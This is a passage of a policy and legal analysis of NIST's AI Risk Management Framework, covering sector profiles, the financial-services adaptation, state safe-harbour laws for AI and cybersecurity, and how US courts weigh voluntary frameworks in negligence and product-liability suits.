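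### Two companies that follow it

Suppose two companies each develop a tool that summarises patient records, and both tell hospitals that they follow the AI RMF.

| Function | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The head of product approves each launch | A committee that includes doctors approves each launch and can overrule the head of product |
| Map | Staff identify missing drug allergies as a risk | Staff identify the same risk and consider separately patients with very long records |
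| Measure | An engineer checks 50 summaries and finds 1 serious error | Doctors check 2,000 summaries and find 40 serious errors |
| Manage | The company accepts error rates up to 5%, so it launches | The company accepts error rates up to 1%, so it delays the launch |

Both companies found an error rate of 2% but reached opposite decisions, and Company A knows much less about its product. If its 50 summaries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the rate could be twice the company's own limit. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year with Company A's tool might get anywhere from about 50 to more than 10,000 serious errors. Company B's interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%. Yet Company A has done something under all four functions, and nothing in the AI RMF clearly makes its claim false.

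NIST gave more detail on such products in its generative AI profile of July 2024. The profile covers twelve risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for false statements that a model presents confidently, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It also suggests just over 200 actions, which NIST ties to subcategories of the AI RMF. Company A could find advice there on testing for confabulation, but no maximum error rate. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the profile can help organisations choose the actions that best fit "their goals and priorities", so a company still decides how much to do.

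### How profiles and crosswalks carry a framework

A profile adapts a framework to a sector, technology or use. It keeps the framework's items and adds priorities, explanations and references for its intended readers. Writing one for hospitals or power companies therefore doesn't require negotiating a new set of categories first.

In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that NIST designed it to complement the AI RMF, which covers broader risks such as bias. The draft proposes priorities for the framework's subcategories, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and lists sources on how to achieve each outcome. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*,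 these sources include a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a framework from Databricks, a data and AI company. A citation by NIST can thus give a vendor's advice some of NIST's authority, much as the AI RMF Playbook brought readers to SR 11-7.

In February 2026, KPMG told clients in *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) that the profile, then still a preliminary draft, might become a benchmark of cybersecurity diligence "for regulators and others". Such a prediction can help to fulfil itself, because if enough compliance departments prepare for a benchmark, a regulator that later adopts it will be asking for what many firms already do.

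A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. NIST publishes crosswalks between the AI RMF and several other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI against which auditors can certify a company. Crosswalks save work because a company that has documented its risk assessments for one purpose can see where they fit in another framework. They can also be misleading, because two matched items cover the same subject but may differ in rigor. One may involve an outside audit and the other only a paragraph that the company writes about itself. Matching also adds no new testing, so Company A could match its test of 50 summaries to any number of standards and still have tested only those 50.

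### The financial sector's version

Banking guidance had influenced NIST's advice on AI through the Playbook. NIST's own framework then shaped guidance for finance in February 2026, when the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the document adapts the AI RMF to the "operational, regulatory, and consumer protection considerations" of finance. CRI developed it with more than 100 financial institutions and other bodies, including NIST. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes that its use is voluntary, and the intended users include banks, insurers, investment firms and outside suppliers.

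The financial version keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds a fourth level of 230 control objectives. Each objective describes something an organisation should achieve through its policies, processes or technical safeguards. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) gives an example from the govern function, where one NIST subcategory covers understanding, managing and documenting the legal requirements that apply to AI. CRI's first objective under it is to identify and monitor laws, regulations, contractual obligations and sector requirements, build them into the policies and operations that govern AI, and verify compliance as they change. A companion guide gives five sample controls for each objective and four examples of evidence that the controls work.

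A firm first answers a questionnaire on topics including the business impact of its AI, its use of outside suppliers and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages, which determines how many of the 230 objectives apply. The number rises from 21 at the first stage, where AI plays no part in critical decisions, to all 230 at the last, where AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data or the firm develops its own models. This gives a small credit union a manageable place to start, although the firm assesses itself and has some reason to choose a lower stage.

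CRI added more detail on oversight than on testing. The govern function accounts for 19 of NIST's 72 subcategories (26%) but 81 of CRI's 230 objectives (35%). The measure function accounts for 31% of the subcategories but only 59 of the objectives (26%). Map has 47 objectives and manage has 43. These counts don't show how demanding each objective is, but they suggest that the sector found it easier to agree on who should be responsible for AI than on how to test it.

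The extra level makes a firm's claims easier to check, because an auditor can ask for the suggested kinds of evidence. But it doesn't define what is good enough. KPMG describes the sample controls and evidence as illustrative and "directional", so two banks could meet the same objective with tests as different as those of Companies A and B.

It is unclear whether examiners will expect banks to follow the financial version. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls it a "remediation blueprint" and asserts that state regulators look to such guidance to understand emerging best practice. That is plausible, since state agencies supervise most US banks, but the firm also advises companies on such matters. At the federal level, the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners has its own structure, with sixteen components grouped into six pillars.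 A bank that has arranged its controls under NIST's four functions may need another crosswalk to prepare for an examination.

KPMG lists the banking guidance SR 11-7 among the financial version's main references. The banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7 about two months after the Treasury released the new framework, but the framework's objectives don't depend on that source alone.

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) is now trying to take its version abroad. In its *Response to Consultation*, CRI asks the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, to cite its AI framework beside NIST's in a report on sound practices for AI. CRI argues that firms need a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls, and notes that its framework connects to the Cybersecurity Framework and the CRI Profile, so a firm can extend the assessments it already carries out.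 This is a good practical reason to choose it, and it means a decade of cybersecurity work can give NIST's AI framework an advantage over a rival that might be just as good.

### Revision and new drafts

The AI RMF is also open to political change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These edits need not affect the framework's four functions, but they could change the list of items under them as well as the wording. Version 1.0, for example, has a category on workforce diversity under the govern function. If a supplier has promised to follow "the NIST AI RMF" without naming a version, the edits could change what it has promised. A similar question arises for statutes that name the framework.

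In August 2026, NIST's online edition of the AI RMF described a new version as "in progress", although other websites claimed that version 2.0 was already out. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), whose publisher last reviewed its sources in October, still uses version 1.0. In April, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, the field for which it wrote the Cybersecurity Framework.

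NIST has also been publishing narrower documents, several of which deal with matters that version 1.0 leaves open. For security, it is preparing "control overlays", which adapt its large catalogue of security controls to AI systems. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft gives engineers and auditors common names for attacks and defences, which other standards can use. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about responding to AI failures and attacks. The report identifies future work, including updating NIST's guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying how responsibility is divided among a model's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users.

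Other documents concern measurement, where NIST has the most expertise. In August it published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method has four stages and helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Company A might design a better test using this method, but it would still choose the test. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extent to which AI improves what people can do.

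NIST's new evaluation platform comes closer to a common test. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme. If developers cannot train on the data, their scores should be harder to inflate and easier to compare. If such a test existed for medical summaries, a hospital could ask two suppliers for their results on it. The hospital, or someone it trusts, would still have to decide what score was high enough.

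### What is known about adoption

Company A and Company B would both count as users in a survey of whether companies use the AI RMF. Such a survey can show that a framework is well known, but not what its users do. The early figures for the Cybersecurity Framework had the same weakness.

Companies may overestimate how closely they follow the AI RMF. KPMG reports that many organisations believe they align with the framework's principles but find gaps when they apply them to large language models. KPMG helped write the financial version and sells services based on it, so it benefits if clients think the original is not enough. KPMG cites a Treasury report on AI in finance, for which the department gathered 103 comment letters from financial firms, technology providers, consumer groups and others. Such letters can reveal a common difficulty but do not measure how many firms have it.

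Documents that organisations have built from the AI RMF are better evidence of adoption than survey answers, because writing them takes work. They include Hackensack Meridian Health's evaluation procedure, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide and CRI's control objectives. NIST also links to examples of organisations that use the framework, although these are presumably among its more enthusiastic users. Together, these documents and examples show that organisations in health care and finance have adopted the framework, but not that they have changed their conduct.

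That would require records of companies' decisions, such as launches they delayed or products they rejected after a review. Even Company B's delay might have had another cause. Its approval committee included doctors, and the company might have tested 2,000 summaries even if NIST had never published anything about AI.

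## How do legislatures give voluntary frameworks legal force?

NIST cannot penalise a company that ignores its frameworks, but a legislature can attach legal burdens or rewards to them. US states have done so in four ways. The weakest is to require disclosure. California, for example, makes developers of frontier AI disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. New York has a similar requirement.

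An affirmative defence is stronger, because a firm that proves it followed a framework can defeat a claim or a penalty. A presumption of compliance goes further by shifting the burden of proof to the other side, which has to show that a firm following the framework broke the law. The strongest technique is to require firms to have a programme that conforms to a framework, so that a firm without such a programme breaks the law even if it has harmed nobody.

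### Ohio's defence for data breaches

Ohio pioneered the affirmative defence in cybersecurity with its Data Protection Act of 2018. A business that loses customers' data and faces a lawsuit can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the frameworks that count:

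- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework
- NIST's SP 800-171
- NIST's SP 800-53 and 800-53A, a larger catalogue of security controls and a guide to assessing them
- the assessment framework of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services
- the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation
- the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards

A business may choose one framework on the list or combine several. It can also use the payment card industry's security standard, but only together with another listed framework. Businesses already subject to certain federal laws, such as the security rules for health data, can rely on those laws instead.

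The Act does not define reasonable conformity further, but it adds some conditions. The business must "create, maintain, and comply with" its programme, so a policy that nobody follows should not qualify. The programme's scale must suit the business's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. A dental practice can therefore do less than a hospital chain under the same framework. When a listed framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme. A business that relied on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, presumably had until February 2025 to adapt to version 2.0.

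The Act's defence covers only tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. It does not apply when a customer sues for breach of contract. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018), a law firm's analysis, notes that legislators called the Act "an incentive" and denied that it set a minimum standard. They apparently wanted to stop plaintiffs from arguing that any business that hadn't adopted a listed framework had been careless.

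Proving conformity is difficult, ZwillGen points out, because a defendant has no NIST certificate to show the court. The defendant would probably need an expert to compare its programme with the framework, and the plaintiff could hire another to disagree. ZwillGen also asks why a business would choose SP 800-53 when the slimmer SP 800-171 earns the same protection.

Ohio's legislature expected the defence to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others sooner, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). But a judge can rarely decide a factual defence like this before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and by then the defendant has paid heavy legal costs. Eight years after the Act took effect, the defence's value in court is still unproven. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor a later survey by another law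 firm, Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), cites a case that a defendant won with it. Such a case may exist, and the defence could also help a business negotiate a cheaper settlement, which would leave no judgment to cite.

Other states copied the idea but changed the terms.

| State and year | What a qualifying business gains | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | A defence to claims over poor security, and over its response to a breach if it followed its own protocols | It may design its own "reasonable security program", but loses the defence if it knew of a threat and did nothing |
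| Connecticut, 2021 | Protection from punitive damages only | It has six months to adopt a revised framework |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defence to tort claims over data breaches | Its programme must cost at least as much as its maximum probable loss |
| Texas, 2025 | Protection from exemplary damages, which punish the defendant | It must have fewer than 250 employees |

Governors vetoed similar bills in Florida and West Virginia in 2024. Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies from class actions over cyber incidents unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, and neither state requires companies to follow a framework to get this protection. A Tennessee company has less reason to adopt NIST's framework than an Ohio company, since it gets some protection without doing so. Nevada, by contrast, has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the card industry's private standard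 since 2010, and it shields those that comply from damages unless they were grossly negligent or acted intentionally.

### Colorado's duty and defence

Colorado was the first state to use these techniques in a broad AI law. Its 2024 Act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. Companies using such systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and they had to maintain a "risk management policy and program" aligned with NIST's AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. A lender with no such programme would have violated the Act even if its system treated every applicant fairly.

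The Act also gave companies an affirmative defence in lawsuits by the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce it. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a company had to prove that it had discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and had then cured it. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another framework at least as strict as the Act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

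A lender that found its model rejecting too many older applicants could have fixed the model and then claimed the defence. But the AI RMF has no pass mark, so it is unclear how the lender would have had to prove that it followed the framework. Companies A and B, the two suppliers of medical software, could both have claimed to follow it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have made that half of the defence easier to prove.

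The Act also treated a bank as fully compliant if its examiners applied "published guidance or regulations" on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. Colorado therefore let guidance substitute for the statute, but only if the guidance imposed requirements, which guidance cannot formally do. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, would also have been a poor fit because it did not focus on discrimination.

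None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 after industry criticism. A federal lawsuit then led to a stay of enforcement because a replacement law already looked likely, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor approved the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

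The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, gives companies no defence for following a voluntary framework, and it does not mention NIST, ISO or any AI risk management framework. IRMI describes the defence as part of a law about to take effect, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) correctly reports that legislators removed it. Until the provision expires in 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that appears fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Only insurers can be deemed compliant by following other rules, and those rules are in a binding Colorado insurance law, not a voluntary framework.

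The new law requires companies to notify people before an automated system influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with authority to change the result. An official can check whether a rejected applicant received an explanation much more easily than whether a lender conforms to the AI RMF.

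Companies that prepared for the 2024 Act now have programmes that Colorado no longer requires. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks, without having counted, that many businesses probably adopted such procedures before the June deadline, and it expects compliance teams to debate whether to keep them as good governance. This impression fits Gutierrez's finding that soft law worked better when firms expected binding law to follow. A framework can gain users from a statute that never takes effect, and legislators can remove its legal weight in a single vote while the users' committees and templates stay in place. The programmes then depend on support from customers, managers or other states, and a company that needs to cut costs can drop them without breaking Colorado's law.

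### Texas and Montana

Texas's AI law took effect in January 2026. It forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily penalties if the violation continues.

Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Summaries of the law often describe this defence as a reward for following the AI RMF, but following the framework is not enough without the discovery. A company that discovers the violation through outside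 feedback or its own testing does not need to follow any framework. Texas law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they follow NIST's guidance, so the framework adds little to a defendant's position.

The defence also fits the offences poorly. A company violates the ban on intentional discrimination only if it meant to discriminate, in which case it is unlikely to learn of the violation from a review. The defence could help mainly where an employee acted with an intent that senior managers did not share.

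Montana chose the strongest technique but worded it weakly. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires an operator to write a risk management policy when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must be one that "is reasonable and considers guidance and standards" in the AI RMF, an ISO standard (its number misprinted as 4200) or another recognised framework, so an operator could consider NIST's advice and reject most of it. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and a plan it has already prepared under federal requirements satisfies the requirement.

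The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires facility operators to have a risk management policy that considers a framework, although the Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. It contains no penalty for operators without a policy. The bill's title once referred to "shutdown capabilities" for these facilities, but legislators replaced that phrase with the risk management policy. An inspector could have tested whether an operator could switch a system off, but operators can much more easily satisfy a requirement to consider a framework.

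Montana's and Texas's laws both refer to the latest version of NIST's documents and, unlike Ohio's, give companies no time to adapt to changes. If NIST removes material from the AI RMF, as the White House has told it to, the meaning of these laws will change without a vote in either legislature.

### The 2026 bills

Legislators in other states have proposed variations on all these models. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that would go beyond California's disclosure rule by requiring AI developers to adopt a plan that incorporates outside standards. Most leave the choice of standards open instead of naming NIST or ISO. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability lawsuits if they followed such standards. In Washington, House Bill 2157 would presume that a company following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 had complied with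 the law. A New York bill would require a conforming programme and let the attorney general decide which other frameworks qualify.

Montana's Act also inspired bills in other states. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require risk management policies for infrastructure controlled by AI, and a House committee has advanced it. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee.

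### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

Critics of safe harbours argue that they encourage companies to produce documents instead of reducing risk. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that advises businesses, welcomed Colorado's new law partly because it replaced "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks" with clearer rules. Defenders can reply that small businesses often have no security programme, and that a legal reward helps offset the cost of starting one.

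Suppose a retailer has a 2% chance each year of a data breach lawsuit that would cost it $2 million, for an expected cost of $40,000 a year. A working security programme costs $25,000 a year and halves that chance. A binder of policies that nobody follows costs $5,000 and does not reduce it. Assume that the retailer pays nothing if a court accepts its defence. The table gives the retailer's expected annual cost, including the programme.

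| | No defence in law | Defence succeeds 80% of the time, but only for the working programme | Defence succeeds 80% of the time for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Binder of policies | $45,000 | $45,000 | $13,000 |
| Working programme | $45,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |

Without a defence, the retailer's cheapest choice is to do nothing. If courts can recognise a working programme, the defence makes running one the cheapest choice, and the retailer's customers are safer. But the retailer will buy the binder instead if courts accept it just as readily. With these figures, the binder becomes the cheapest choice when courts accept it more than 40% of the time.

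The dispute therefore depends largely on how well courts can distinguish real compliance from "paper" compliance. Crowell & Moring warn clients that the latter will not qualify, and the wording of Ohio's Act supports them. A trial is also a tougher check than a self-assessment, because a plaintiff's lawyers have a strong incentive to find policies that the retailer ignored. But if most cases settle, courts seldom make that check, and with no known successful defense to study, a retailer has to guess what a court would accept.

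Quinn Emanuel reports that data breaches in the US rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, but most states had no safe harbour, so the national total is weak evidence of whether safe-harbour laws worked. A better test would compare breaches at similar businesses in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after Ohio's 2018 law.

Iowa's spending rule could be an attempt to exclude cheap programmes that exist only on paper. But if the retailer's maximum probable loss is $2 million, it would have to spend $2 million on security to earn the defence under Quinn Emanuel's reading of the rule, and the $25,000 programme would not qualify. To qualify under the liability bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, a developer would instead have to test and audit its system and send the attorney general a data sheet describing the foreseeable risks, the results of adversarial testing and the steps it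 took in response. A developer that had done no testing would struggle to fill in that sheet honestly. Companies that only use AI would need just a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards, so a paper programme might still be enough for them.

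## What weight do courts give to voluntary frameworks?

Ohio's data-breach law lists the security frameworks that can protect a business in court. In most lawsuits over harm from AI, no statute does this, so the judge or jury must decide whether the company was careful enough. Either side can offer a voluntary framework as evidence, which US courts usually hear but seldom treat as conclusive. No court is known to have relied on NIST's AI RMF in a decision. Two recent complaints against OpenAI rely heavily on the company's own policies and promises.

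### A framework in a negligence case

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her harm. Suppose the record-summarising tool sold by Company A, the less careful of the two suppliers described earlier, omits a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor relying on the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

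Company A argues that it followed the AI RMF because it did something under each of the four functions. The patient's expert replies that an organisation following the framework should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and that one engineer's check of 50 summaries demonstrated very little. The AI RMF matters here mainly as evidence of breach. It cannot create a duty towards the patient, because NIST has no power to impose one, and it does little to show what caused her reaction.

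A judge would probably let the jury hear both sides and explain that following the framework is relevant but not decisive. Breaking a statute is more serious because, under a doctrine called negligence per se, the violation can itself prove breach if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The textbook example is driving at night without lights. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a case against a Michigan electricity company in which the court treated the industry's safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of negligence, but the company's breach of a federal permit supported a finding of negligence per se.

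### When a whole industry is careless

Courts have long compared defendants with their neighbours and competitors. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and the fire spread to nearby buildings. He sincerely thought the haystack was safe, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person. Common practice is useful evidence of what such a person would do, and it can also show that a precaution is affordable. In 1982 New York's highest court allowed a tenant injured by a glass shower door to rely on evidence that landlords commonly used shatterproof glass.

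However, the law can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings. Some tugs carried radios, but this was not the industry's general custom. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. He wrote that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

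Hand later expressed the underlying comparison as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution it omitted (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose Company A could have checked another 1,950 summaries for $20 each, or $39,000 in total. Its tool produces 100,000 summaries a year, of which 2% contain a serious error, and one in 1,000 of those errors injures a patient, with an average loss of $100,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the extra checks would pay for themselves within a year if they prevented about a fifth of the injuries. On these figures, a jury could find Company A negligent even if every competitor also tested only 50 summaries.

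The same reasoning limits how much protection a popular framework can give. If every supplier followed the AI RMF as loosely as Company A, that would not make the practice reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is persuasive largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and AI frameworks are too new to reflect much. Railways and carmakers had decades of accidents to learn from before their technical standards became law. NIST published the AI RMF only two months after ChatGPT's release.

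Courts defer more to custom in medical malpractice, where they ask what competent doctors ordinarily do. AI developers are unlikely to get the same treatment soon, because they have no licensing body that sets entry requirements and disciplines members. But jurors judging a technical system may find a recognised framework reassuring, and Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that courts could be tempted to accept one as good enough.

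### Defective products and punitive damages

An injured person can also sue over a defective product under strict liability, without having to prove that the maker was careless. In design defect cases, courts ask, depending on the state, whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

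The AI RMF fits these questions poorly because it mostly covers how an organisation manages risk. Company A's approval procedures do not show whether its tool was safe. The patient might do better to show that the company could have displayed every recorded allergy beside the summary. Pennsylvania's supreme court has taken this distinction between conduct and product furthest. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) it barred makers from defending a design by showing that it complied with industry standards, because such evidence shifts attention from the product to the maker's conduct. California's courts admit evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost.

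Courts also haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI over her teenage son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the main claims, including product liability claims, to proceed, but this early ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

Following a standard can help a defendant more when the claimant seeks punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for safety. In a 2015 case over a forklift, a federal court in Georgia rejected punitive damages partly because the machine met industry and workplace-safety standards. Fryc, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists cases in which compliance was not enough because the manufacturer resisted safer designs to save money, or knew of a remaining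 danger and did not warn people.

Those exceptions create a risk for companies that follow the AI RMF. Company A's records of the allergy risk and the serious error in its test help show that it followed the framework, but they also help the patient prove that the company knew of the danger before launch.

### Do courts already use the AI RMF?

In the article's summary, Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care, but in the body Fryc claims only that courts *can* use them. The cases cited support only the weaker claim. One concerns a school playground, another a cruise line, and others cars, a tyre and a scaffold. *Garcia* is the only one about AI, and Fryc cites it to show that people are suing chatbot companies under product law, not that a court applied a framework.

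Hurwitz and Lu survey a larger set of cases and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. They also observe that courts have adopted few AI frameworks. They and Fryc agree that a court may consider the AI RMF, but their findings conflict with Fryc's further claim that following such standards can be "dispositive in most strict liability cases". The decisions they survey give little support for that claim, apart from special situations such as a Michigan statute that protected makers of federally approved drugs.

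The survey covers 107 decisions from the legal database Westlaw. Hurwitz and Lu searched for the names of standards bodies and for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then kept the decisions that discussed standards in a relevant way. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised the cases. Hurwitz then gave the summaries and a detailed outline to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey and the part on AI. Hurwitz revised that draft.

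This method can show what kinds of argument courts encounter, but not how often each succeeds. The sample omits settled cases and most unreported ones, and the article doesn't count outcomes, so "almost never" is a judgment rather than a measured rate. Most of the decisions it discusses concern physical products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. At least one citation is also wrong. "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", cited in a footnote, appears to merge two separate cases cited elsewhere in the article, so lawyers should check individual citations before relying on them. The main conclusion is more reliable because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and decades of later law.

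Neither article cites a decision that relied on the AI RMF. One may exist, since the search terms that Hurwitz and Lu list do not include NIST. The closest example they give involves a different voluntary document. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering society's classification of driving automation to show that its system required constant supervision. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025, though it is not clear from the verdict what the jurors thought of the classification.

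### What a standard can help to prove

Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases partly by what each side wanted to prove with a standard. The same document may be acceptable evidence on one point and misleading on another.

| Point in dispute | Standard | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | An industry policy that a seed company had allegedly undertaken to follow | Rejected the claimed duty in a case about purely financial loss |
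| Breach or defect | International (ISO) standards | Let the jury consider them as one factor |
| Feasibility of a safer design | A standard published after the maker sold the product | Allowed it as evidence that a more stable design was possible |
| What the industry knew | An electrical standard from 1975 | Found that it could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
| The user's own fault | A standard on the use of hammers | Excluded it because jurors might think it legally bound the user |
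| False claims about a product | Standards that a seller advertised meeting | Allowed expert evidence that the seller had not tested for compliance |
| Punitive damages | Industry and workplace-safety standards for forklifts | Rejected punitive damages where the machine complied |

Courts also ask whether a standard applies to the defendant. Several have stopped experts from using federal workplace rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. A similar objection would arise if the injured patient's expert cited SR 11-7, the withdrawn banking guidance, against Company A, which is not a bank. The expert could reply that SR 11-7's principles of independent testing suit any model that informs important decisions. Some courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Jaycox v. Terex*, a federal court in Missouri let an expert use "equivalent" standards when none covered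 the product directly, and left the other side to attack the comparison at trial.

This objection would apply less to the AI RMF, since NIST wrote it for every sector. NIST's public drafting process might also make it more credible. One court in the survey trusted ISO standards partly because of how they were developed, but another noted doubts about whether a standards committee represented a broad range of interests.

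Many of these disputes are about expert witnesses. Before an expert can testify in a federal court, the judge must find the expert's method reliable. Naming a standard is not enough, and in one case a court excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in a report but never applied them. The patient's expert would therefore have to explain which part of the AI RMF calls for better testing and why 50 summaries are too few. The framework sets no minimum sample size, so the explanation of why 50 is too few would depend mostly on the expert's own knowledge of statistics and medicine.

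### Lessons from data breaches

Courts have ruled on companies' digital security for longer than on AI, and their decisions suggest that records of a working security programme matter. In *Guin v. Brazos Higher Education* (2006), a thief stole a laptop containing unencrypted student loan data from the home of a lender's employee. A federal court in Minnesota ruled for the lender, which had current risk assessments and written security policies. The court measured those efforts against a federal financial privacy law, so the case is only an indirect precedent for voluntary frameworks.

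*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) involved guidance more directly. Thieves took more than $500,000 from a construction company's account in Maine, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable" under a statute on payments. The court considered the federal banking agencies' guidance on online authentication. The bank had bought the kind of tools that guidance recommends, but the court also examined how the bank used them. Its security system had flagged the transfers as unusually risky, and no one at the bank acted on the warnings. The court found the security unreasonable.

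These decisions have not given companies a clear standard to meet. Tschider (2023), in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, argues that companies regularly analyse their security risks but may not know which practices a court will find reasonable, and that lawyers cannot confidently tell them. A successful attack does not prove that a company was careless, because skilled attackers can defeat strong defences.

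Tschider proposes dividing the duty into a static part, which would reflect the industry's usual practices, and a dynamic part, which would reflect the risks of the particular situation. For example, a clinic might meet the static part by encrypting its records as other clinics do, but fail the dynamic part by ignoring a flaw in its software that it knew criminals were exploiting. A framework can supply much of the static part, but the dynamic part would still be open to dispute.

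### What plaintiffs cite against chatbot companies

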